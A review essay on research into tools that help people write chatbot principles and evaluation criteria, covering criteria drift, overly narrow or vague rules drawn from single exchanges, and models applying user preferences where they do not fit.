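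Every participant had a criterion against hashtags, but one meant that the model shouldn't extract "Nike" from "#Nike" at all, and another meant that it should extract the name without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same code, which looked for the "#" character, so it suited only the second participant. More grading couldn't have helped the first, because every candidate check was based on the same misreading. That participant had worked out what they meant only after grading several outputs, when GPT-4 had already written the checks.

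EvalGen made it awkward for participants to change their criteria as they graded. To add a criterion, they had to wait for the checks to finish, go through the results and start the process again. Only three did anything like this, although more than half said they would have liked to continue refining their checks. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade they no longer believed in, to be consistent with their earlier grades. This meant EvalGen was choosing checks to match an opinion the participant had dropped, although such consistency would be good practice in most labelling work.

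This is a problem for methods that fix the criteria in advance. Some techniques for tuning a model judge need a large set of outputs that experts have already graded against settled criteria. If grading changes the criteria, early and late grades in the set may follow different standards, and the judge then learns a mixture of the two. A list of criteria written before anyone has seen an output will also probably omit faults that nobody expected.

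Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle even with more time, because people were adapting them to the outputs they saw. A new model or revised prompt produces different outputs, which could lead people to change their criteria again. They compare this to courts refining their standards as new cases arrive. The argument is plausible, but 40-minute sessions are too short to show whether people's criteria would still be changing after a week. Some criteria, such as a word limit, seem likely to settle quickly.

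Keeping criteria fixed also has advantages. Adding a criterion after seeing an unexpected fault is clearly learning, but relaxing "all proper nouns" to "most" is harder to interpret. The participants may have realised that their original rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standards to fit what GPT-3.5 could do. A developer who lowers standards in this way will end up with a chatbot that passes its tests because they were loosened to match what it already does. Comparing two versions of a chatbot also requires the same criteria for both.

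Teachers face the same difficulty, as Shankar and colleagues note. They often adjust a marking scheme after seeing students' mistakes, then re-mark earlier work. For chatbot developers, this would mean letting the criteria change at first, regrading old examples after each change, and fixing the criteria before any comparison that matters. This takes more work than grading once, but without regrading, some of the grades will be out of date.

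### Sorting outputs before naming the criterion

In EvalLM and EvalGen, users generally start from a written criterion and then revise it. *MetricMate* (Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that can also start from examples of good and bad outputs.

The researchers first watched six people, mostly software engineers, write criteria for a chatbot that interviews hospital patients before an appointment. As in the ConstitutionMaker workshop, participants could spot a bad answer but struggled to explain what was wrong with it. One singled out an answer containing "it sucks" but could only say that answers shouldn't be like that. Participants also disagreed. One wanted the chatbot to skip remarks such as saying it was sorry the patient felt unwell, while two others saw such remarks as a sign of empathy.

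In MetricMate, a user who can't yet name a criterion can drag outputs into groups. A model then describes how the groups differ, and the user can turn a description into a criterion. This resembles ConstitutionMaker's suggested rationales, except that the model has several examples to compare instead of one reply. That should make it easier to tell an incidental detail from what the user cares about, at least if the user has sorted the outputs consistently.

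Each criterion then breaks down into smaller statements that an output can pass or fail. "Friendliness" might become a check for greetings and another for a friendly tone. Under each statement, the tool shows sample outputs that pass and fail. A user who disagrees with a verdict can reword the statement or reverse the verdict. MetricMate puts the corrected verdicts into the judge's prompt as examples for evaluating the full set of outputs, so a user can correct the judge without rewording the statement.

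The design is sensible for people whose criteria are still changing, but Gebreegziabher and colleagues had not yet tested whether it works, and listed a formal user study as their next step. Other tools of this kind have been used more. In *EvalAssist*, Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) report several hundred users inside their own organisation for a system for building, testing and sharing criteria.

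### Newer tools and newer judges

*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the EvalGen paper, presents Attune, a tool meant to get around criteria drift by deriving the criteria from the data. Attune scores any collection of texts, such as essays or patient records. A model compares many pairs of texts and gives reasons for preferring one to the other. Attune merges the reasons into a list of criteria, then assigns scores that contradict as few of the comparisons as possible. It also writes rules that describe what the texts with each score have in common. Users can edit the criteria and the rules, or drag a text to a different score.

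Tests of Attune with GPT-4.1, a fairly old model by then, show that explicit criteria can make a model a much more accurate judge. Given a short prompt, the model matched clinicians' scores for only 36% of 86 simulated emergency patients. Adding the dataset's written guidelines to the prompt raised this to 78%. The same change raised accuracy from 12% to 41% for essays, but only from 54% to 56% for the relevance of search results. Attune did better than the plain prompt in every case, reaching 60% on the patients without guidelines and 86% with them.

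Eight experts in fields including law and healthcare then used Attune for 35 to 40 minutes each. Several added a criterion or two, and several deleted some, but they rarely went back to the criteria after this first inspection. This looks like evidence against criteria drift, or at least that drift slows when the first list comes from all of the texts rather than only the few a person has read.

However, the experts kept changing their standards, and spent most of the remaining time correcting scores and adjusting the scoring rules. In Chopra and colleagues' worked example, a clinician decides partway through that only unresponsive patients should get the highest severity score. This considerably changes what counts as a top score but leaves the list of criteria the same, so a count of edited criteria wouldn't capture this kind of drift. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't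 show whether Attune's users changed their minds less than EvalGen's did.

People using newer judges still find criteria hard to word. In *MultEval* (Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), four teaching experts wrote criteria together for a judge based on GPT-5. They weren't sure how specific to be or whether to include examples, and they couldn't predict whether a change of wording would affect the judge. One suspected that rewording made no difference. The tool let them check by running the judge on both versions, but they didn't test this systematically in their half-hour session.

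*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), a study that followed a team building a teaching chatbot, found that experts made their criteria more descriptive when they reviewed them for a model judge, mostly by clarifying the questions that guided its ratings. The experts may have been learning how to write for a judge rather than changing what they valued. *iRULER* (2026) offers help with that kind of writing. Its users define a rubric for giving feedback on a piece of text, and the tool can give the same sort of feedback on the rubric itself, similar to EvalLM's reviewer.

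Model judges have become better at applying criteria, at least where the criteria are easy to check. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate a phone for a user, compared a model judge with human annotators on 100 attempts at tasks. They agreed on 95.7% of the individual criteria, with a kappa of 0.89. That is far above GPT-4's 0.485 in Kim and colleagues' test, but it is much easier to judge whether an agent met a stated requirement than which of two stories is better. Only one person rated each attempt, so the test doesn't show how well people would have agreed with each other.

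A more accurate judge doesn't remove criteria drift, because drift is a change in what the person wants. It might make drift easier to notice, because a larger share of surprising verdicts would come from the criterion rather than from the judge's mistakes. None of these 2026 studies repeated the EvalGen experiment with a stronger judge to test this.

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, studied a related problem they call "judge drift", in which the judge and its instructions stay the same but it agrees less with people because the conversations it grades have changed. They ran judges based on GPT-5.4-nano and Gemma 4 over streams of 500 turns from online shopping conversations, and changed the mix of cases partway through. Repeatedly rewriting the judge's prompt using human ratings could restore its performance, although no single rewriting method or schedule was best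 for both judges.

When a judge and its users disagree, a developer would need to know which kind of drift is responsible. If the conversations have changed, new examples and a revised prompt may be enough. If the users have changed their minds, the old ratings are wrong as well, and tuning the judge to match them will make it worse. Kleinkop and colleagues used existing annotator ratings and treated them as correct throughout, so their experiments cover only changes in the conversations.

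## How easily people write principles with these tools

The eight professionals in the early workshop found principles hard to write without help. To see whether the finished ConstitutionMaker made this easier, Petridis and colleagues ran a user study in 2023 with 14 people from a large technology company. The participants included designers, software engineers, data scientists and user researchers, and all had written at least a few prompts.

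In this within-subjects study, each participant spent 20 minutes writing principles with ConstitutionMaker and 20 minutes with a plain version, where they saw one reply at a time and wrote every principle by hand. They could rewind the conversation in both versions. Each participant used one version for VacationBot, the holiday planner, and the other for FoodBot, the meal planner. The researchers varied the pairing and the order. They asked participants to act as chatbot designers and aim for at least 10 principles per bot, but to write only those that would help future users.

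Participants then rated both versions on a 7-point scale.

| Average | ConstitutionMaker | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Could write rules that guide the bot effectively | 5.79 | 4.00 |
| Found it easy to turn feedback into rules | 5.86 | 3.93 |
| Could write rules quickly and efficiently | 5.86 | 3.64 |
| Had to work hard mentally | 3.00 | 5.21 |
| Principles written per chatbot | 6.78 | 4.42 |

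All these differences were statistically significant, and 12 of the 14 participants preferred ConstitutionMaker. Kim and colleagues found a somewhat smaller drop in mental demand with EvalLM, which also has a model do part of the work.

Participants' answers about whether they could think of more diverse rules did not differ significantly between the versions (p = .06), and participants felt that they had written fairly varied rules by hand too. Fourteen people are too few to show that the versions were equal in this respect. Still, participants wrote about 50% more principles with ConstitutionMaker without clearly feeling that their principles were more diverse.

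### Where the extra principles came from

| Source of principle | Reason chosen from suggestions | User's own reason | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 37 | 3 | 40 |
| Critique | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Rewrite | – | – | 13 |
| Written by hand | – | – | 14 |

Participants wrote 95 principles with ConstitutionMaker and about 62 with the plain version, a total estimated from the average. Forty of the ConstitutionMaker principles began with praise. Without them, its total would be 55, so praise accounts for the whole increase.

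With the plain version, people mostly wrote a rule when the chatbot did something they didn't want. One participant said "what I more naturally do is write corrective rules", and saw no need for a rule if the bot was already doing the right thing. With ConstitutionMaker, participants usually read the three replies, picked their favourite, and praised it if it had a quality that their principles didn't cover yet. One participant asked FoodBot for easy vegetarian dishes, liked a reply that explained why each dish was easy, and clicked a suggested reason that mentioned those explanations. People used critiques when they disliked all three replies.

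Petridis and colleagues think that people who see only one reply may not realise how much the model's answers vary. If that reply is good, they may assume the bot always answers this way, when the next user might get a worse one. The participant planning a family trip saw the variation because only one of her three replies said the hikes suited young children. When she later used the plain version, she missed having alternatives: "Sometimes, I don't know what I'm missing".

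This is a good reason to write rules for behaviour users already like, but only if the model doesn't reliably behave that way. If it does, the rule lengthens the prompt without improving the behaviour, or even makes it worse by overemphasising one detail. The researchers didn't check how often the praised behaviour would have appeared without the principles, so some of the 40 principles may have changed very little.

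Users took nearly all their reasons for praise from the tool's suggestions but typed most of their reasons for critiques. Petridis and colleagues say that people typed a reason when no suggestion captured theirs, so the model seems to have been much better at guessing what people liked than what they disliked. That makes sense, because what a person likes is usually in the reply, where the model can find it. A complaint is often about something missing, as with the Japan itinerary that ignored the user's interests, and this is harder to guess because any reply leaves out many things.

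Another explanation is that users are less selective about praise than about critiques. An annoyed user has a particular complaint and will reject suggestions that miss it, whereas a pleased user may accept any accurate compliment. If so, principles based on praise would reflect users' priorities less closely than those based on critiques. The counts fit both explanations. A newer model would probably suggest better critiques than the 2023 model did, so people might write fewer of their own today.

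Participants found rewriting cumbersome compared with saying what they liked or disliked. Some also doubted that natural language was the best way to control everything. One who wanted shorter replies found it "a little weird" to ask for them in a written rule and imagined a slider instead. *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026) describes a chatbot builder for teachers that offers something similar, with adjustable traits that each add a fixed instruction to the system prompt. But the teachers' workshops concentrated on two free-text boxes, one for the bot's purpose and one for its rules, so they don't show whether the preset traits are easier to use. The builder copies the teachers' text into the prompt as written, so it gives them less help with wording than ConstitutionMaker gave technology professionals.

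### People outside the technology industry

The Roleplay-doh study is a better test of whether the process suits people who don't normally write prompts. Louie and colleagues recruited 25 counsellors from a freelancing site, an online peer-support platform and a university to build AI patients with the tool. Each counsellor described a person they had found hard to support, then spent 30 minutes chatting with an AI version of that person and giving feedback.

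On the same 7-point scale, they gave average ratings of 6.04 for guiding the patient effectively, 6.12 for ease, 6.3 for efficiency and 3.20 for mental demand. They created a median of five principles each, most of which needed no editing. Many liked that the tool organised their thoughts into rules without them "needing to word it perfectly".

These ratings are about as good as ConstitutionMaker's, even though Roleplay-doh shows only one reply and has counsellors type their own reasons. Converting feedback into a rule may therefore be what most makes the work feel easy. The evidence for this is weak because the counsellors never tried a version that required them to write principles by hand. Instead, the study compared simulated patients that had principles with ones that had none. One of the researchers was also present at the sessions, which may have encouraged kinder ratings.

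The counsellors had the advantage of remembering a real person. Petridis and colleagues had chosen holidays and meals because most people have some experience of planning them, but they acknowledged that their participants might have lacked knowledge or strong opinions about either, and suggested testing the approach with experts. Despite their expertise, one counsellor found it hard to think of rules, and another said that it took time to be specific. Louie and colleagues suggested offering templates based on feedback that worked well for earlier users.

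*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) is a larger study of people without programming skills, but it tests content filters rather than chatbots. The 37 participants, all social media users, each labelled 100 YouTube comments by whether they would want them removed. They then spent up to 15 minutes building a filter in each of three ways: labelling examples, writing rules, and describing in a prompt what to remove. The researchers scored each filter against its maker's original 100 labels, a kind of objective check that the ConstitutionMaker study lacked.

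Writing prompts was generally the fastest method and produced the best filters, mainly because those filters caught more of the unwanted comments. But participants found labelling easiest when they had an intuition about what to remove but couldn't define it, and prompts easiest when their preferences were already fairly clear and general. This supports the idea behind ConstitutionMaker's praise button, that people can recognise a good example before they can explain what is good about it.

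Participants had trouble refining their filters with all three methods. With prompts, performance often stopped improving within the first five minutes. Some people responded by pasting wrongly classified comments into the prompt as examples. A chatbot can go wrong in more ways than a filter, so adding rules may keep improving it for longer, but the ConstitutionMaker study didn't measure whether the last principles people wrote were as useful as the first.

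### What stops people giving feedback

All of these participants gave feedback because a researcher asked them to. The WildFeedback figures suggest that people rarely do so in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues conducted 16 half-hour interviews and identified four barriers to giving feedback, which they call common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. In each case, the chatbot's failures and the user's make each other worse.

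Common ground breaks down when the chatbot loses track of the goal, a problem 10 of the 16 people mentioned, and the user restarts or gives up. Verifiability is a barrier because chatbots make things up, and users under time pressure skip the checks that would show them what to correct. Communication is a barrier because users struggle to word a complaint and the chatbot rarely asks what they mean. Informativeness is a barrier because users often repeat a request without adding detail, while the chatbot does either more or less than they asked.

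People also had limited patience. One person stopped giving feedback if the chatbot got basic things wrong more than twice, and another abandoned any task that wasn't working within 15 to 20 minutes.

Tools like ConstitutionMaker mostly address the communication barrier. Saved principles should also make restarting easier, since the user doesn't have to repeat them. But the tools do little to help someone who can't tell whether an answer is true.

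Sharma and colleagues then built FeedbackGPT, a ChatGPT-like interface with additional ways to give feedback. Users can comment on highlighted passages, undo steps, compare replies side by side, and open a panel of model-generated questions about a vague complaint. Twenty people each wrote one text with FeedbackGPT and another with ordinary ChatGPT, spending at least 20 minutes on each text. The researchers then classified every message in which a participant gave feedback.

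| Average per participant | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that referred to the goal | 32% | 58% |
| Feedback specific enough to act on | 66% | 91% |
| Feedback that was clearly worded | 78% | 85% |
| Characters per feedback message | 242 | 585 |

All the differences were significant except the one in clear wording. People still typed requests as vague as "Need one more version". Users' messages may have been longer partly because FeedbackGPT attached the highlighted passages to them.

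Better feedback took more work, and nine of the 20 participants felt the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them. Participants didn't rate their texts or productivity significantly higher than with ChatGPT. FeedbackGPT got people to contribute more, whereas ConstitutionMaker reduced their effort by having a model supply much of the wording, and often the reason too. A tool can therefore feel easy partly because users contribute less of their own thinking, which ratings of ease don't measure.

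### How far to trust the ratings

Asking participants is a sensible way to measure ease and mental demand, which are matters of experience, but a much weaker way to measure whether principles guide a chatbot effectively. Petridis and colleagues had only participants' impressions of effectiveness, such as their sense after rewinding a conversation that the bot was better at following principles written with ConstitutionMaker.

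People can fail to notice that a tool has improved their prompts. Park, Zamfirescu-Pereira and Kulkarni (2025), in *Model Behavior Specification by Leveraging LLM Self-Playing and Self-Improving*, tested VisionForge, a tool for writing prompts that stop a chatbot from doing something specific, such as discussing a forbidden topic. A model plays the part of various users, and VisionForge flags the conversations in which the chatbot does the forbidden thing and revises the prompt. In a study with 12 people, chatbots made with VisionForge avoided the unwanted behaviour 22% more effectively, but the participants believed they had done equally well without the tool. A follow-up with 60 other people confirmed that the VisionForge chatbots stayed off the topic without becoming less helpful or accurate.

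Sharma and colleagues' participants, by contrast, felt that FeedbackGPT helped them express their feedback, but the researchers' coding showed no significant gain in clarity. ConstitutionMaker's rating of 5.79 for effective guidance is therefore weak evidence that the chatbots improved. Its participants also rated both versions together after using them, when they could easily tell which one had the extra features.

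The target of 10 principles may also have affected the results. Petridis and colleagues set it to give participants a concrete goal, and stressed that it was only encouragement. The target was the same for both versions, so it can't explain the difference by itself, but it favours whichever version makes adding a principle quickest, and clicking a ready-made compliment is very quick. Participants averaged well below 10 with both versions, so they probably felt some pressure to keep adding principles until time ran out. Without a target, they might have praised fewer replies.

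The plain version lacked the alternative replies, the suggested reasons, the conversion into principles and the rewriting option, so we can't tell from the ratings which of these mattered. Petridis and colleagues argue, based on what participants said and did, that the alternatives helped people notice what could be better, while the suggestions and the conversion helped them put it into words. One participant said that even when a generated principle wasn't quite right, it was "50% of the way there" and easy to build on. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require removing one feature at a time.

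It is also hard to predict how well people without prompting experience would have done. They might gain more from the help, since they have more trouble wording rules, but they might also be worse at noticing when a well-worded principle doesn't match what they meant.

### Whether ready-made reasons express the user's opinion

Nearly half of the principles people wrote with ConstitutionMaker (45 of 95) came from a reason a model had suggested. Petridis and colleagues say these suggestions help people move from an intuitive reaction to a deliberate explanation of it.

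There is some evidence that people settle for a reason that merely sounds right. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 online participants choose the better of two AI responses and explain each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps, and the explanations they gave were about as long as those for their real choices. One person had chosen a reasonable answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the person praised it as "specific and accurate".

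Wu's experiment shows how readily people can produce a reason for liking a text they had just rejected. This is a problem for the reasons users type as well as those they click, and it matters more in a tool that turns the reason into a rule than in one that records only which reply the user preferred. However, ConstitutionMaker doesn't swap replies, and Wu's participants could no longer see the alternative when they explained their choice. Some may also have noticed a swap without saying so.

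Reasons written by a model can also change people's judgements. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate the plausibility of answers to everyday questions after reading an argument by GPT-4o for the answer, against it, or both. They compared 3,000 of these ratings with earlier ones from people who had seen no arguments. On a 5-point scale, arguments against an answer lowered its average rating by 0.94 points for one set of questions and 0.76 for another. Arguments in favour barely changed the overall average, but they raised the ratings of wrong answers by nearly half a point and lowered those of correct ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that people may have started to doubt an obvious answer when the model argued only that it was plausible.

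If people react to chatbot replies in the same way, suggested critiques would influence them more than suggested praise, but ConstitutionMaker's users mostly did not choose the suggested critiques. Suggested praise could still make a mediocre reply look better than it is. But users had already decided to praise a reply before they saw the suggestions, so the suggestions probably affected which quality they praised more than whether they liked the reply. Neither experiment tested this. Researchers could test it by asking people to write down their own reason before they see any suggestions, then checking how often they click a different one.

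## Why a rule drawn from one exchange is often too narrow or too vague

One participant in the ConstitutionMaker study asked VacationBot to help him narrow down a few holiday options. The bot replied with questions, although it had no principle about doing so. He liked this and picked a suggested reason that praised the bot for asking about his budget before recommending a destination. The tool turned that reason into the rule "Ask the user their budget before providing vacation options." Petridis and colleagues report that the bot then asked only about budget before making a recommendation.

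The participant praised good behaviour, but the resulting rule made it worse. Although the rule didn't forbid other questions, the model seems to have treated the one it named as the only one it needed to ask. This principle is over-specific, meaning that it applies too narrowly because it is tied to an incidental detail of the exchange it came from. A current model might well keep asking its other questions, even though the rule doesn't require them.

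People who wrote rules by hand tended to make the opposite mistake and write rules that were too vague. One participant using the plain version wrote "Be cognizant of the user's dietary preferences" for FoodBot. They wanted the bot to ask about preferences and allergies before producing a meal plan, but the rule mentions neither the asking nor the timing. Under-specified principles like this often had no effect on the bot's replies, which frustrated the people who had written them.

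Petridis and colleagues say that people "often" under-specified principles with the plain version, and that over-specific ones were less common with ConstitutionMaker, at one point calling them "rare". They give no counts for either, so this is their impression of 14 sessions. Over-specific rules may also be easier to miss. If a rule is too vague, the user can see that the next reply is no better than the last, but a narrow rule produces exactly the behaviour the user praised, so the user has to notice the questions the bot has stopped asking.

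The researchers attribute the vague rules to the plain version's resemblance to an ordinary chat. One participant said that in it "you can simulate yourself as the user a lot better", and people who felt like users wrote what a user would say, such as "be cognizant of my dietary preferences". A waiter who heard this would know to ask about allergies, but the rule doesn't tell a chatbot to do so.

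### One exchange fits many rules

The budget exchange is consistent with at least three rules, and each has further cases that would count against it.

| Rule, from narrow to broad | A case that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Ask about the budget before suggesting holidays | The user is just as pleased when the bot asks about travel dates instead |
| Ask about constraints, such as budget, dates and group size, before suggesting holidays | The user is also pleased when the bot asks whether they prefer beaches or museums, which is a taste rather than a constraint |
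| Gather context before giving any advice | The user asks which of two airports is closer to the city, and is annoyed to get a question back |

The original exchange fits all three rules equally well, since a bot following any of them could have asked about the budget. They would all still fit if the bot asked ten more people about their budgets and everyone liked it. To choose between the rules, we need cases where they lead to different replies. If the user reacted as the table describes, we could conclude that the bot should find out about constraints and tastes before recommending a holiday but answer simple factual questions directly, which isn't quite the same as any of the three original rules.

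Petridis and colleagues point out that programming-by-example tools face the same ambiguity. A user supplies some inputs and the outputs they should produce, and the software writes a function that fits. Many functions may fit, so the tools offer ways to clarify which one the user meant. ConstitutionMaker instead picks one rule and leaves the user to edit it.

The tool's conversion prompt is designed to produce specific, conditional principles, which probably encourages narrow ones. But it also turned praise for child-friendly hikes into a rule about considering anything the user had said earlier. Since the same prompt can produce rules that are too narrow or too vague, always telling the model to be more general (or more specific) wouldn't solve the problem.

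Collecting feedback one reply at a time makes this problem worse, and the researchers partly blame it for the budget rule. The suggested reasons describe a single reply, so that reply's details end up in the rule. Someone judging the whole conversation would be more likely to see the budget question as one step in finding out what the traveller wanted, and to praise the chatbot for that wider effort. One participant suggested going through a full conversation as a user before analysing it as a designer. Petridis and colleagues also propose having a model play different kinds of traveller, such as a parent looking for a family trip nearby, to give designers complete conversations to critique. They didn't test either idea. A whole conversation is still only one case, though, and if the traveller never mentions money, it can't show whether the budget matters.

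### What models do with unstated requirements

When a rule leaves out details, the model has to fill them in. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models do this correctly in *What Prompts Don't Say*. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks, including giving travel advice, and wrote prompts that each stated only half of a task's requirements. They then checked answers from GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and o3-mini against both the stated and unstated requirements.

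In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They were good at guessing requirements about format (70.7%) but poor at guessing conditional ones (22.9%), such as warning travellers about the weather. The FoodBot participant's unwritten rule was also conditional, since it applied only when the bot was about to produce a meal plan. So people probably most need to spell out when the bot should do something. Stronger models guessed somewhat better, and today's would presumably do better still.

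Yang and colleagues also found that the models met 65.2% of the requirements in developers' existing prompts without being told. The models followed each requirement less reliably as the prompt gained more of them, so stating everything isn't a good answer.

### Feedback applied where it does not belong

A principle that is too specific changes too little of the chatbot's behavior. The opposite error is applying feedback to situations it was never meant for, which a model can do even when the user specifies where the feedback applies.

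Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, tested this with 100 pieces of feedback in the style of "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss," each meant for only some situations. The researchers wrote half, and GPT-4 wrote the rest. They tried each piece on requests it covered, on unrelated requests, and on "near-scope" requests, which resemble the covered ones but fall outside the feedback. For example, one piece asked for code without explanation for specific Python coding questions. It covers a request to write a queue in Python. A question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing is near-scope, and one about when the Haitian revolution began is unrelated.

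| Method, using Mistral 7B | Adherence where the feedback applies (higher is better) | Change where it doesn't apply (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| The same, but reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

Both scores measure how much the model's answers changed after the feedback, with 0 meaning no change. The prompt included an instruction to use the feedback only where relevant, yet the model's other answers changed almost as much as the ones it was supposed to change. Having the model first reason about relevance reduced the unwanted change, but also made it follow the feedback less where the feedback did apply.

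C3PO, the researchers' own method, trains the model instead. GPT-4 invents requests that the feedback covers and near-scope requests that it doesn't, while unrelated requests come from an existing dataset. The model answers all of them as usual, then revises its answers to the covered requests to follow the feedback. Training minimises a loss with three terms:

L = L<sub>DPO</sub>(covered) + λ<sub>1</sub> L<sub>SFT</sub>(unrelated) + λ<sub>2</sub> L<sub>SFT</sub>(near-scope)

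The DPO (direct preference optimization) term trains the model to prefer its revised answers to its original ones. The SFT (supervised fine-tuning) terms train it to keep giving its original answers everywhere else, and the λs set the weight of those terms. Of the methods tested, this one best balanced the two goals. But Mistral 7B was a small model even then, GPT-4 did most of the scoring, and someone who can only edit a chatbot's prompt can't use C3PO.

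Larger and newer models still make this error. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) stored preferences such as a humorous tone or a nickname in the memory of ten models, then had them write formal messages on the user's behalf. Gemini 3 Pro applied 86% of the preferences that didn't suit the message, and GPT-5.2, the best of the larger models, applied 41%. Because one user liked answers from a comedian's perspective, a model wrote to a tenant-screening company that the user's rental history was as empty as "a salad bar at a donut convention".

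The mistake is more understandable because these preferences came without conditions. When Yoon and colleagues added an instruction to use only preferences that suited the task, Gemini's rate of this mistake fell to 13% and GPT-5.2's fell to 22%. Gemini still applied 85% of the suitable preferences, down from 89%. So stating a condition helps a lot, at least when the condition is obvious, such as not joking with a landlord.

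Less obvious conditions are much harder. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,227 pairs of situations in which the preference and the request stay the same, but the preference should guide only one of the two answers. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. The user has plenty of credit in the first situation, but only enough for the self-serve urn in the second. Claude Opus 5 sensibly recommended a pour-over in the first, but in the second it told the user to skip the urn and buy coffee somewhere else later.

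The eight models, which included GPT-6 Astra, used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the pairs and got both answers right in only 4% to 18%. When they chose from four ready-made replies instead, seven of the eight got more than half the pairs right. A stricter prompt reduced GPT-6 Astra's rate of using the preference in both situations from 71% to 54%.

These figures probably understate the models' performance a little. Lu and colleagues left out pairs in which an answer covered both possibilities, such as one order if the user is alone and another if they have company. Many users would be happy with such an answer, and some coffee drinkers would agree with Claude about the urn. But models in late 2026 often identify the right reply and then write a different one that preserves the preference.

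A tool faces both problems if it learns preferences from past feedback and leaves the model to work out when each one matters. *CUPID* (2025) tested ten models on this task. All had precision under 50%, meaning more than half of what they inferred was wrong or irrelevant to the situation, and recall under 65%, meaning they missed over a third of what mattered.

### Clarifying questions and contrasting examples

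The participant with the budget rule could probably have fixed it by answering one question, such as whether he cared about the budget in particular or about the bot learning his plans. Petridis and colleagues suggest using a model to generate such questions, though they didn't build this feature. If someone writes that the bot should ask follow-up questions, the model could respond with "What kind of follow up questions should be asked?" and update the rule from the answer.

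Others have built similar systems. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), a model asks the user open questions or invents edge cases for them to label. The researchers report that this overcame many of the difficulties of writing prompts and labelling given examples. *Eliciting Specifications* (2026) describes an agent that lists possible readings of a programming task and asks at most three or ten questions before writing a specification. A similar limit seems wise for chatbot users, because the people interviewed about giving feedback quickly lost patience.

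Questions work best when the user knows the answer but didn't think to say it. People often don't know the answer until they see an example, which is also why criteria drift occurs. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) recommends letting people compare alternatives, react to concrete examples and express preferences they aren't sure of before the system acts on them.

The choice of examples also matters. Variation theory, a theory of learning, holds that people grasp a concept better when one important feature changes and the others stay constant. *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (2024) applies this theory in a tool called Mocha. Mocha generates examples that match the pattern a model has learned but probably belong in a different category, so that the person's corrections show where the pattern is wrong.

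For VacationBot, a tool could show three replies to the same request that differ only in whether they ask about budget, dates or favourite activities. A user who liked all three would have eliminated the budget rule in a few seconds. But ConstitutionMaker's three replies might differ in many ways or hardly at all.

The clearest numbers on contrasting examples come from training models. When Stephan and colleagues trained only on requests the feedback covered, leaving out near-scope and unrelated ones, unwanted change rose from 0.150 to 0.517 and adherence fell from 0.563 to 0.326. This shows that a model needs examples of where feedback stops applying, but not whether people write better rules after seeing such examples.

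### Pooling many comments

When one comment fits many rules, another option is to collect many comments before writing any rules. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025) does this for AI agents that browse the web, play games or work with people. Someone reads or takes part in a complete run and makes one comment on it. The comment isn't attached to a particular step, so a model splits it into separate points and matches each to the behaviour it refers to. Another model then groups similar behaviours into criteria, each with a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour.

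In one run, a person complained that the agent hadn't chosen the iPhone 14 or 15. A rule written from that comment alone could easily have applied only to iPhones. The model instead linked the complaint to the agent's selection of an iPhone 16 Pro from a menu, and grouped it with similar errors under "Element Interaction Accuracy".

Zhu and colleagues prompt the model to group only very similar behaviours, but not to limit a criterion to one website or character. To decide how finely to divide the feedback, AutoLibra generates 20 sets of criteria of different sizes and measures each set's coverage, the share of people's points that it captures. Among the sets with nearly the best coverage, it picks the one that produces the fewest verdicts nobody had mentioned. The best sets covered between 60% and 88% of the points, depending on the kind of agent, and did almost as well on comments the model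 hadn't seen. Removing the good and bad examples from the criteria reduced coverage by up to 30%, so a definition alone evidently leaves a lot unclear.

### Learning a rubric from a reviewer's comments

Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, apply pooling to the comments that reviewers leave in the margins of a text. The result is a rubric, or list of criteria, for commenting on new texts. Each criterion has at least four parts. The one about citations in research proposals shows what they do:

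- The condition says when to comment, in this case when a specific factual claim or a mention of existing studies has no citation.
- The concern says what to point out and in how much detail, here the missing reference.
- The boundary separates the criterion from its neighbours, and excludes general introductory statements and sentences that are merely unclear.
- The examples pair real passages with the reviewer's comments, such as a claim about surgeons using Microsoft's HoloLens headset and the comment "Citation needed!"

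The budget rule had a condition and a concern, but no boundary or examples. One boundary could have been that the budget is only one of the things to ask about.

A model writes a first rubric from the training comments. Another model call then receives the rubric, a text, and a passage the reviewer commented on, but not the reviewer's comment. It writes its own comment and lists the criteria it used. A judge compares the model's comment with the reviewer's, scores it from 0 to 10 for raising the same concern at the same level of detail, and explains the score.

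For every passage, the method keeps one record of the two comments, the score, the explanation and the criteria used. A model reads these records and revises the rubric. It can add a criterion for a concern the rubric missed, split one that is too broad, clarify a boundary, or merge duplicates. This repeats for ten rounds, and the researchers keep the version that scores best on a separate set of texts. The main experiments used Gemini 3.1 Pro for all of these tasks.

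The revision prompt includes the instruction "GENERALIZE ONLY ENOUGH". It also includes warnings against fitting criteria to the cases shown and against turning them into generic checklists, which are the two errors in the ConstitutionMaker study. The model can check its guess against dozens of other comments, which it can't do when the prompt contains only one exchange.

Yoshida and colleagues tried this on nine tasks. Only two used real margin comments, because public collections of them are scarce. For the other seven, a model wrote the comments from existing lists of criteria.

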